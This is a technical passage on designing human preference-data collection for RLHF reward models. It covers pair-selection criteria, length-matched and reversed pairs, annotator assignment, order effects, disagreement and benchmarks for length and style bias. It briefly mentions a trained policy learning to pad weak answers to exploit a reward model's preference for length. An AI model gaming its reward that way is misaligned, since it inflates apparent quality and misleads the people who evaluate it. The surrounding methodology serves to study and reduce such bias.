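The last factor, xᵀM⁻¹x, is the variance of the pair's predicted score gap, so the program favours pairs whose gap is still hard to predict. Suppose the team has already labelled 1,000 ordinary pairs. For a new pair in which the better answer is one unit better and one unit longer, the variance is 0.0044. It is 0.0111 if the two answers are equally long (a matched pair) and 0.04 if the better one is a unit shorter (a reversed pair). The reversed pair adds nine times as much as the first pair and 3.6 times as much as the matched pair.

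Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a greedy rule of this kind for agents. Their method collects a batch of behaviour before picking the comparisons, so several people can label at once.

Applying the rule requires p, which depends on the weights that the labels are meant to estimate. The designer can start from a guess or average the criterion over a range of plausible weights, as *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) does for surveys. This Bayesian averaging makes the design less sensitive to one bad guess.

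Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design accounts only for the uncertainty in each score gap, not for the gap's size. Suppose one pair's gap is between 0.5 and 2.5, and another's is between −0.1 and 0.3. The first range is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so the team already knows which answer people prefer. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair next. Their criterion divides the standard error of each gap by the gap's size and minimises the largest result.

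Their methods beat existing ones at predicting people's choices and at picking the best of several answers. Both tasks depend only on the order of the scores. Training a policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so it matters a great deal whether the first gap is 0.5 or 2.5. Putting two nearly tied answers in the wrong order does little harm, because they are worth almost the same.

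### Choosing pairs by their effect on the policy

D-optimal design treats errors in all directions alike. Han and colleagues instead ask which errors would harm the trained policy. They propose generating many answers per prompt, which is cheap, and labelling only the most useful pairs. Their criterion is to minimise

tr(I Σ⁻¹).

For scores that are weighted sums, Σ is, up to a constant, the average of x xᵀ over the chosen pairs. The matrix I describes how the same features vary among the best policy's answers to a prompt. An error in a feature's weight matters more if the policy's answers vary a lot in that feature. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Both bounds on the policy's shortfall equal this trace times a constant, divided by the number of labels, so doubling the number of labels halves them.

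Under this criterion, the value of matching in the example depends on what the trained policy will write. The table gives the trace when quality and length keep their correlation of 0.8 in the policy's answers and when they become uncorrelated. A lower trace is better.

| Pairs labelled | Correlation stays at 0.8 | Correlation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 2.00 | 5.56 |
| 11% matched with full spread | 1.96 | 4.93 |
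| 40% matched with full spread | 2.25 | 4.33 |
| 20% with length reversed | 1.60 | 2.60 |

If good answers stay long and weak ones stay short, attributing some of the effect of quality to length does little harm, and matched pairs are barely worth including. If training breaks the link between length and quality, for example because the policy learns to pad weak answers, the same mistake does serious harm, and the best share of matched pairs rises from about 11% to about 40%.

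Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate the design from the reference policy. They prove that this design is nearly as good as one calculated from the best policy if the two policies are close enough. The correlation in a team's current outputs is therefore an unreliable guide if the team expects training to change output length a lot.

They first tested the method in simulations where they knew the true reward. One simulation had 200 prompts with 16 candidate answers each, which gives 24,000 possible pairs, and 12 features determined the reward. The policy's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier method based on experimental design, and 58% to 61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another method. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, Dope would need 4% to 79% more labels to match these results,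 and the one-batch ActiveDPO would need about 2.5 times as many.

A simpler rule, which drew answers for comparison in proportion to how often the reference policy produced them, did badly in the simulations. When a policy strongly favours a few answers, most comparisons under this rule are among those few and provide little information about the rest. Choosing pairs uniformly at random worked better, though not as well as the optimised design.

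The next test used IMDb film reviews and a small language model, GPT-2-large, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one version, the program chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. In the other, it had 175 prompts with eight answers each and chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. In both versions, the program's choices led to more reward than arbitrary choices did for the same amount of change from the reference policy.

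Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public dataset and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on them. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. Training on the selected pairs gave higher win rates than training on an equal number of arbitrary pairs, at all three levels of randomness in the model's output. But the dataset supplies only one pair for each prompt, so this experiment tests which conversations to label rather than which of many answers to compare. Arbitrary pairs are also a weak baseline. The simulations, whose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, provide the better estimate of the gains.

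### Pairs that are too similar to judge

Real annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, especially when two outputs are nearly the same. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) showed people videos of simulated robots and asked which robot did better at a task such as running as fast as possible. As the difference in true reward shrank, people chose the robot with the higher reward less often. The model also predicts this, so the finding alone doesn't show that similar pairs need special treatment.

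In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) let people skip pairs they couldn't tell apart. When the rewards differed less, people skipped more pairs and made more mistakes on those they labelled. A skipped pair takes an annotator's time but gives no label, and the information matrix doesn't account for this.

Guessing also reduces the information each label provides. Suppose annotators choose at random on a share g of the pairs and otherwise choose according to the model. When choices are close to even, the information per label is multiplied by (1 − g)². If people guess on 40% of near-copies, each label provides 36% as much information as it would without guessing.

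The disagreement rule, which picks the pairs on which several reward models differ most, makes the problem worse. Mu, Luan and colleagues show that it favours similar outputs because the logistic curve is steepest at a score gap of 0, where small differences between the models' scores change their predictions most. With the same small errors in the scores, the variance of the predicted probability is about 30 times as high at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 3.

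CLARIFY learns from past labels which segments people can tell apart. A neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers, so that clearly different segments lie far apart and ambiguous pairs lie close together. The program then favours pairs at distances where earlier answers were mostly clear, and applies the disagreement rule to the remaining pairs. In a test on a walking robot, human labellers made 100 comparisons in each of three runs.

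| Result | CLARIFY | Disagreement rule (OPRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could label | 63% | 53% |
| Labels that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Trained policy's reward | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 pairs shown, CLARIFY yielded about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, while the other method yielded 36 and 18. Three runs is a small sample, but the difference in reward is large relative to the variation between runs.

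Choosing only the clearest pairs lowered success rates in tests with a scripted teacher. A version that did so turned a dial successfully 61% of the time, compared with 78% for the full method, and swept a block into a hole 49% of the time, compared with 68%. Mu, Hu and colleagues suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another.

S-EPOA takes another route to distinct pairs. Before any labelling, the agent learns a range of different skills without a reward. The program then scores a pair of segments by

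(1 + difference in the skills' predicted returns) × (1 + disagreement between reward models),

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Like STAIR's score for matching phases, this balances two aims and rules nothing out. A pair with an obvious winner can score as high as a pair of near-copies on which the reward models disagree. The method beat earlier ones in most simulated tasks when the scripted teacher answered at random on close pairs.

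For robot arms, *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by how the arm moves. It discards segments in which the arm hardly moves, then picks pairs whose main directions of movement differ. Adding SENIOR to two existing methods raised the average success rate on six tasks from 53% to 86% and from 54% to 97%. These gains also reflect a new exploration method. The labels came from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes, so the results don't show that people find its pairs easier to judge.

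Two answers can be close in overall score and still differ in many ways, so the advice to avoid similar pairs is compatible with the statistical preference for near-ties. If a pair differs by an amount d in only one feature, and that feature has weight w, the gap in score is g = wd. The information about w is proportional to g² · p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people choose the better answer. It is highest at a gap of 2.4, where p is 92%. At a gap of 0.5, the team would need about 7.5 times as many labels for the same precision. A matched pair should therefore differ clearly in the feature under study. Near-ties are informative when large differences offset each other, for instance when one answer is more accurate and the other much clearer.

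### How many features should differ at once

Pairs with large, offsetting differences are hard for annotators to judge. Researchers in marketing and health economics face the same difficulty in discrete choice experiments, where people choose between products or treatments described by several attributes. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that reasonable guesses about how much people value each attribute lead to more efficient designs, because the options can then be made more equal in overall appeal. But *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) compared 44 experiments with different designs and found that people's choices became less consistent as statistical efficiency rose.

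People may also stop weighing the attributes against each other. *Are efficient designs used in discrete choice experiments* describes a case study in which many respondents looked at a single attribute when the design was highly efficient, then weighed several when the researchers lowered the efficiency. Factual errors could have this effect in RLHF. If annotators always reject the answer with an error, their choice between a flawed answer and a correct one gives no information about which tone they prefer, however much the tone differs.

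Kessels and colleagues recommend partial profiles, in which the options in each choice are equal on some attributes, and which attributes are equal changes from one choice to the next. When the options are equal on a dominant attribute, people have to consider the others. The researchers give the example of a survey in which software users compared two displays of a statistical result. The displays could differ in seven attributes but differed in only three at a time.

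Balanced incomplete block designs rotate the features fairly. For seven features, A to G, the sets ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF let each feature vary in three sets and each pair vary together in exactly one. If no perfectly balanced design exists for a given number of choices, a D-optimal design comes as close as possible.

Partial profiles make the estimated weights less precise. If 1,000 pairs vary all seven features independently, each weight has a variance of 0.004. If only three features vary at a time, each one varies in about 429 pairs, and the variance rises to 0.0093. To make up for this, annotators would have to be more consistent, so that the same difference in features produces a score gap about 1.53 times as large relative to their errors. Information grows with the square of this ratio, and 1.53² is about 7/3, the factor by which the variance rose.

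Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, measured the gain in consistency in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. People made 21 choices between two imaginary states of health, each described by five attributes such as mobility and pain. In some groups, the two states always matched on three of the five attributes, which the researchers call overlap. Some groups also saw severity marked in shades of purple, or the differing attributes highlighted.

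| Design | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency relative to no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 13.7% | baseline |
| No overlap, shades of purple | 9.8% | about the same |
| Overlap | 9.6% | +33% |
| Overlap, highlighting | 8.2% | +64% |
| Overlap, shades of purple | 7.3% | +67% |

With three of five attributes equal, each attribute varies in 40% of the choices, so consistency has to rise by about 58% to break even. By this rough count, overlap alone did not raise consistency enough, and overlap with visual aids raised it slightly more than enough. The count somewhat understates the benefit of overlap, because fewer differences also keep choices closer to an even split, and fewer people gave up. Only the groups without overlap were less consistent in their first three choices than in later ones.

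Overlap also leads people to consider more of the attributes. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues found in *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* that overlap or colour coding alone raised the number of attributes people took into account to three of five, and that using both raised it to four. The best amount of overlap is still unknown, but the researchers suspect that it lies between the small amounts in earlier studies and the amount in their own, where three of five attributes overlapped.

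These results come from short tables of attributes, but annotators in RLHF read whole answers. Two answers may share most of their features and still look no easier to compare. The closest equivalent in RLHF is a rewritten pair with the edited passages highlighted. But highlighting can also change what people value. In the Dutch experiment, it made people give more weight to severe health problems and less to moderate ones.

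One compromise is to include the most important features in every comparison and rotate the rest. In *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, every choice showed how and when patients would take a drug, plus three of six other attributes in rotation. A designer could similarly let correctness vary in most pairs and rotate tone, formatting and length, while keeping some pairs in which both answers are correct.

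### From a pilot to the final shares

How much matching eases the task depends on the annotators and the outputs, so a team should measure the effect before committing its budget. Jonker and colleagues ran a pilot with 200 people per sample and used the answers to improve their designs. A team with 1,000 labels could use the first 200 for a pilot, split evenly between matched and unmatched pairs, and record how often people skip a pair and how long they take. The pilot labels remain part of the final dataset.

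The team can then estimate consistency for each type of pair. For type t, it fits the probability of choosing the first output as

σ(kₜ θ·x),

where σ is the logistic function and k is 1 for ordinary pairs. The value of a type per hour of labelling is proportional to

(share of pairs labelled) × k² × (information from the feature differences) / (minutes per pair).

In the 1,000-label example, filtered matched pairs gave as much information about quality as ordinary pairs. If matching makes people 33% more consistent, each filtered pair gives as much information as 1.77 ordinary pairs, so filtering is worthwhile. If instead people are no more consistent and skip 30% more of the matched pairs because the answers are too alike, each filtered pair gives only about 0.7 times as much information as an ordinary one.

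A small pilot can reveal only large differences. With 100 labels of each type and a quality weight of about 1, the estimate of k is uncertain by roughly 30%. By comparison, Jonker and colleagues had more than 11,000 choices in each group. Unless the pilot shows a large difference, the team should start from the calculated design and revise the shares after every few hundred labels.

For two features like those in the example, a reasonable start is 700 ordinary pairs, 200 reversed pairs and 100 matched pairs with a wide spread in quality. The variances are then 0.0049 for quality and 0.0054 for length. Most of the pairs are ordinary because these cover what the policy writes, including features that nobody recorded. The matched pairs give an estimate of the quality weight that doesn't depend on the formula for length. The final fit should keep a separate k for each type of pair, because otherwise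 more consistent choices may inflate the reward model's estimates of differences in quality.

The last share of the budget is for pairs that link the blocks. A design that compares short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones also needs some pairs that compare a short answer with a long one, just as a task needs linking pairs between its phases. If the other weights are already well known and each answer in a pair is about equally likely to be chosen, n linking pairs estimate the difference between two blocks with a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.1 for 400.

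With more than two blocks, precision also depends on which blocks are linked. Suppose a team has five blocks and 100 linking pairs. If it links each block only to the next, with 25 pairs per link, the standard error is 0.4 between neighbours but 0.8 between the first block and the last, because the errors add up along the chain. If it spreads the pairs over all ten combinations of blocks, with 10 pairs each, the standard error is 0.4 for every combination.

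Spreading works less well when distant blocks differ a lot in score, as the early and late phases of a task often do, because the winner is too predictable. In that case, the team should link neighbouring blocks and put more pairs on each link.

Pairs that link different prompts or topics are usually a lower priority, since the policy doesn't choose its prompt. In some of the pairs that link blocks, the better output should come from the lower-scoring block, so that the difference between the blocks doesn't become a confound.

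## Assigning pairs to annotators and ordering them on the screen

Once a team knows how many pairs of each type to label, it has to decide who will judge them. An annotator is also a block, so if one person judges both outputs in a pair, that person's general leniency cancels out. People differ a lot in leniency. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5 when they rated one item at a time. When annotators compared items in pairs, their rankings agreed more closely.

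A person's tastes don't cancel. Suppose annotator j scores an answer by its quality, plus tⱼ points for every 100 words. If answers A and B have qualities a and b, and A is l hundred words longer, the gap is

a − b + tⱼ l.

The taste for length therefore affects every pair whose answers differ in length. A taste for a certain tone or political slant works the same way.

### When annotators line up with topics or times

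A team might give all its coding questions to programmers and all its medical questions to nurses. Suppose that, for the average annotator, 100 extra words are worth 0.1 points in code and 0.3 in medicine, but that programmers value them 0.2 points less than average and nurses 0.2 more. The estimates from their labels would then be −0.1 for code and 0.5 for medicine, a difference of 0.6 instead of the average annotator's 0.2. If each group instead judges half the pairs in each topic, the groups' preferences roughly cancel out.

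Some crossings of annotators with topics or languages are impossible, because few people can judge every topic or read every language. Annotators who read two languages can link the judgments in those languages by judging pairs in both, much as linking pairs connect the phases of a task.

If a team collects matched pairs first and ordinary pairs later, a difference between the two types may only reflect annotators improving with practice. According to Lambert, vendors typically deliver preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and teams expect to discard more of the early batches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch such drift.

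Annotators' criteria can also change within a session. Lyu, Das and colleagues (*FARPLS*, 2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. One participant first thought it essential not to knock a can over, then changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. The researchers built a labelling system that starts with varied pairs to help people form their criteria. In a test with 42 people, the system made labels more consistent, but labelling took longer. The system also adjusts the order of pairs by difficulty, which makes the effects of difficulty and time hard to separate. A varied warm-up followed by a random order avoids that problem.

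Another open question, which Lambert credits to John Schulman, is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Prompt writers may favour answers that agree with them, but separating the roles is impractical in long conversations. A second annotator can judge some of the pairs afterwards for comparison. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) did this for code in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. Their annotators' majority choice matched the original user's on 83% of code completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. Each figure is based on 30 examples, so the standard errors are seven to nine percentage points.

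### A design for four annotators

In the simplest crossed design, every annotator judges every type of pair. If learning the instructions for every type takes too long, the team can use a balanced incomplete block design, with annotators as the blocks. In the table, four annotators each judge three of the four types (ordinary, matched, reversed and linking pairs).

| Annotator | First third of session | Second third | Last third |
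|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Matched | Reversed |
| 2 | Matched | Reversed | Linking |
| 3 | Reversed | Linking | Ordinary |
| 4 | Linking | Ordinary | Matched |

Three annotators judge each type, and any two types share exactly two annotators. Each type also appears once in each third of the session, so tiredness doesn't mainly affect the judgments of one type.

Suppose the team wants to know which types of pair take longest to judge. Annotator 2 spends six minutes on every pair and the others spend two, whatever the type. The raw averages are 2 minutes for ordinary pairs and 3.3 for matched pairs, but only because annotator 2 judged matched pairs and no ordinary ones. Annotators 1 and 4 judged both types and spent the same time on each, so a model with one term per annotator and one per type gives an estimated difference of zero between the types.

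Such a fit also uses indirect evidence. Annotator 3 compares ordinary pairs with reversed and linking pairs, and annotator 2 does the same for matched pairs. If one annotator's average for one type has variance σ², the direct comparison of ordinary with matched pairs has variance σ² and the indirect one 3σ². Combining them gives

1 / (1/σ² + 1/(3σ²)) = 0.75σ².

If three annotators had each judged all four types, the variance would be 0.67σ². The incomplete design loses little precision, and each annotator has one fewer type to learn.

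Rows should be randomly assigned to annotators, and so should the specific pairs of each type. Each annotator's pairs should also cover all the topics that person can judge. A larger team can repeat the table for each group of four annotators.

### Which output comes first

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two code completions, one above the other, and randomised which was on top. Users chose the top one 86% of the time. They spent a median of six seconds before accepting it, which suggests that the choice wasn't automatic, and nine seconds before accepting the lower one. Accepting the top completion took a simpler keystroke, so the effect may be smaller where both choices take the same effort.

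The bias can also favour the second output. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second output in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The difference is more than five standard errors, so it isn't chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second outputs, or that annotators favoured the one they read last. Randomising the order would have ruled out the first explanation.

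Position may matter more in longer lists. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) studied what happened when the question site Stack Exchange began showing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. Older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when they were listed first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers.

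The order of the outputs also affects AI judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of four judges' verdicts when they had to pick a winner.

Random order keeps position from favouring either output systematically, but it doesn't remove the effect from the labels. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model that accounts for order:

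log-odds of choosing A = a − b + (α/2)x,

where x is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. If people choose the first of two equally good outputs 86% of the time, α/2 is log(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. An output that is one point better then wins 94% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. Under random order it wins 63% overall, compared with 73% without the bias, and an analyst who leaves out x will estimate a gap of 0.5 instead of 1. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same pull towards 50% in AI judges' choices.

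The fit should therefore include x. The policy has no control over screen position, so engineers can drop the term when they train it.

Tossing a coin to order each pair is enough to estimate an average order effect. With 1,000 labels and choices close to even, the standard error of α/2 is about 0.06, so the team can reliably detect an order effect that moves a choice from 50% to 54%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which AI judges saw the possible scores, and found that exactly balancing the orders had almost no advantage over randomising them.

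Showing some pairs in both orders makes it possible to check whether the effect is stronger for some types of pair. Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, which are log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the score gap, and their difference, 0.98, is α. *AgentLens* (2026) separates the two effects in AI judges' scores in a similar way. When the judges are people, different annotators should see the two orders, because someone who sees both may remember their first choice. A small subset of pairs is enough, which leaves more labels for new pairs.

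People may also differ in this habit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators chose option A in between 52.8% and 70.0% of comparisons. If the better items appeared equally often in each position, this range would be a reason to fit a separate α for each person.

### Several comparisons from one ranking

Annotators can also rank several outputs at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

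The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers are not independent. An annotator who misreads one answer may get up to eight pairs wrong. Many pairs also follow from others, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A ranking of nine answers carries at most log₂(9!), or 18.5, bits of information, compared with 36 for 36 independent choices.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer could appear in K − 1 separate updates. They instead kept all the pairs from a ranking together in one training step and averaged their penalties:

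loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(q, winner) − r(q, loser)).

This improved accuracy on held-out data, and the model had to process each answer only once. As Lambert notes, the averaging also stops prompts with more answers from dominating training.

Standard errors need a separate correction. If the errors of any two pairs in a ranking have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over m pairs is larger by a factor of about

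1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 36 pairs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 8. A thousand such rankings contain 36,000 pairs but give about as much information as 4,500 independent pairs. The true standard error is 2.8 times the usual estimate.

For the weights in a reward, the analyst can add up the errors within each ranking first. Let y be 1 if the first output in a pair won and 0 otherwise, and let u be the sum of (y − p)x over all the pairs in a ranking, where x is now the difference in features. The variance of the estimated weights is then roughly

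I⁻¹ (Σ u uᵀ) I⁻¹,

with the sum running over rankings. If the pairs were independent, the middle term would be close to I and the formula would reduce to the usual I⁻¹. When a few people supply most of the labels, as the twelve returning lawyers did, the analyst should group by annotator instead.

The same dependence affects how a team splits its data. If it puts a random 10% of pairs from rankings of nine answers in the test set, both answers in a test pair will almost certainly have appeared in training pairs too, so the reward model can score well by memorizing them. The team should keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same set, along with any rewrites and repeats in the other order.

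Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by the user who submitted them. They also tested whether reward models carried over to new annotators by dividing their annotators into five groups and leaving each group out of training in turn. The models' accuracy was 72.4% for annotators who had supplied training data and 69.6% for the annotators left out.

### Disagreement that averaging removes

Annotators often disagree, especially about similar outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves picked the same one of four outputs only about 60% of the time.

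Some disagreement between annotators is random error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone picked the better summary 83% of the time and made errors independently, two people would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78%, close to the observed 77%.

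A team that wants precise weights usually does better to collect one label on each of three pairs than three labels on one pair. Both options give a similar amount of information, but three pairs cover more outputs. Repeated labels are mainly useful for studying disagreement, so collecting them on a modest share of pairs is enough.

Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. Researchers in the summary project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. When discussion helps this much, clearer instructions may help more than extra labels.

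Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three most similar, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.84. Part of this rise is automatic, because the procedure removes judgements that disagree.

Discarding those pairs can also remove real differences in what people want. In a manual review of disputed pairs, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people disagreed about formatting, when and how a model should refuse, and what suits users with different goals. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve.

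### Groups that pooling hides

Suppose 60% of annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. Together they choose the longer answer in 56% of pairs. The two groups' weights on length are 1.39 and −1.39, but a pooled Bradley–Terry model estimates 0.24. A policy trained on that weight will write slightly longer answers for everyone, although both groups have strong preferences and 40% of people want shorter answers.

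Anonymous labels can't reveal such groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that if each label records only an unnamed person's choice between two outputs, no estimator can separate stable differences between people from other causes of disagreement. Collecting several labels from the same person can help.

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer half the time overall. This could happen because nobody cares about length, or because half of annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. If each annotator judges two pairs, 50% would choose the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times in the first case, and 68% would in the second. About 60 annotators would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

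Estimating one person's taste takes many more labels, partly because people are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same annotators had given on similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more in over half of these cases. Some of the prompts may have deserved different scores, and comparisons avoid shifts in how leniently a person scores, but these figures still suggest that one or two choices are weak evidence of someone's taste. If the answers in each pair differ by one unit of length and choices are close to even, the standard error of one person's length weight is 0.45 with 20 labels and 0.2 with 100.

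A team can pool evidence across annotators and still let them differ by giving each one a separate tⱼ and pulling these towards the overall average, as with length weights that vary by topic. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a network to infer a person's preferences from a few of their comparisons and adjust the reward model to match. In their language tests, this predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than existing methods. The method needs no information about who the annotators are, but it does need several comparisons from each, so a project that collects only one label per person can't use it.

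If the finished system can adapt to its users, the team should keep these differences in the reward model. If one policy has to serve everyone, the team must choose how much weight each group gets. If the team just pools all the labels, the groups that supplied the most labels get the most weight by default.

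## Checking whether the design worked

Checks are least expensive before anyone labels a pair, because replacing a bad pair then takes only computing time. Later checks can reveal faults that earlier ones can't, and some faults appear only after a team has trained a policy.

### Before labelling

The first check is whether the matched variables are balanced. For each variable, the designer subtracts its value in the answer expected to be worse from its value in the answer expected to be better. The designer can decide which answer should be better from the instructions that produced the answers or from an earlier reward model. The average difference, divided by the variable's standard deviation in the candidate pool, should be near zero, and a common limit in matched studies is 0.1. The designer should also count how often the better answer has the higher value. If lengths have a standard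 deviation of 100 words and the better answer is 8 words longer in every pair, the standardised difference is only 0.08, but a reward model could get every pair right by picking the longer answer.

Designers can use a classifier to look for imbalances in variables that nobody recorded. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two simple classifiers for telling preferred answers from rejected ones by style alone. One uses only how often an answer contains each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other uses five measures, including sentence length and punctuation. A designer can train similar classifiers on some of the matched pairs and test them on 400 others. Guessing would score 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a score above 55% suggests that style helps predict which answer is preferred.

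As a second check, the designer compares the standard deviation of the expected quality gap in matched pairs with that in ordinary pairs. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, filtering for equal length reduced the standard deviation to 60% of its value in ordinary pairs.

The third check is what share of the pool appears in no pair, and so will never be seen by annotators. This share should be broken down by feature, because even if it is only 5% of the pool, it may include every answer over 600 words.

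### After labelling

Teams should report ties, skipped pairs and agreement separately for each type of pair. If matched pairs have many ties and low agreement, the two answers are probably too alike. If almost everyone picks the same answer, the quality gap is probably too large. Comparing agreement between types requires a fair number of pairs judged more than once. With 200 pairs of each type, two judgements per pair and agreement near 70%, a difference of less than nine points between types could be chance.

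Annotators can agree with each other and still judge the wrong thing. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between medical answers. The clinicians also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to 2. The researchers define two rates that a designer can calculate for any such score. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one. The non-informativeness rate also counts equal scores. If the chosen answer scores higher in 45 of 100 comparisons, the same in 40 and lower in 15, the rates are 15% and 55%. A high non-informativeness rate is not necessarily a problem, since two safe answers often get the same score.

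The most preferred model in their table also had the most harmlessness failures, at 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models did not all answer the same questions, so the contradiction rate, which compares two answers within a pair, is the fairer test. Elhassan and colleagues also found that surface features explained slightly more of the variation in choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. But they counted clarity and completeness as surface features, and many designers would consider those part of quality.

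For a matched design, the useful check is to compare how often contradictions occur in each type of pair. If they are common when the chosen answer is longer and rare when the lengths match, annotators are probably giving length more weight than safety.

### After training the reward model

Accuracy on held-out pairs (labelled pairs kept out of training) needs to be reported separately for matched and natural pairs. Suppose the longer answer wins 75% of natural pairs. A reward model that measures only length then scores 75% on natural pairs and 50% on pairs matched for length. In a test set of 900 natural and 100 matched pairs, its overall accuracy is 72.5%, which hides the chance-level result on matched pairs. Good accuracy on matched pairs and poor accuracy on natural ones suggests that the reward model never learned how much the matched variable affects people's preferences.

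Some difference in accuracy between natural and matched pairs is normal. If the quality gap has a standard deviation of one point in natural pairs and 0.6 in matched pairs, and only quality affects choices, even a perfect reward model would agree with about 67% of the labels on natural pairs and 61% on matched pairs. Agreement between annotators on each type of pair shows what accuracy is realistic.

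A check for leftover length bias should compare answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers a policy chooses between. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the five models. When they used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, the chosen answers were worse than before for two of the five models.

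### Tests that vary the style

Public benchmarks offer a ready-made version of the matched and unmatched test. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used language models to produce a correct and an incorrect answer to each of about 1,300 prompts. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

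- *Easy:* the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- *Normal:* both answers have the same style.
- *Hard:* the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored a correct description of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, a version with one wrong word at 4.47, and a longer version with the same error at 4.66.

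The best model in 2024 scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. The hard score was below chance, even though the average was 70.1%. The normal comparisons are also less closely matched than they seem. Among the detailed chat answers without formatting, the incorrect ones average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a reward model that favors longer answers scores lower there too.

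Scores have risen since then. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two answers, ignore those that don't matter, and judge by the rest. The larger version of this model averages 76.1% on the same benchmark, with 92.4% on safety, 75.9% on mathematics, 73.1% on chat and 63.2% on code. These figures are by subject, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the hard comparisons.

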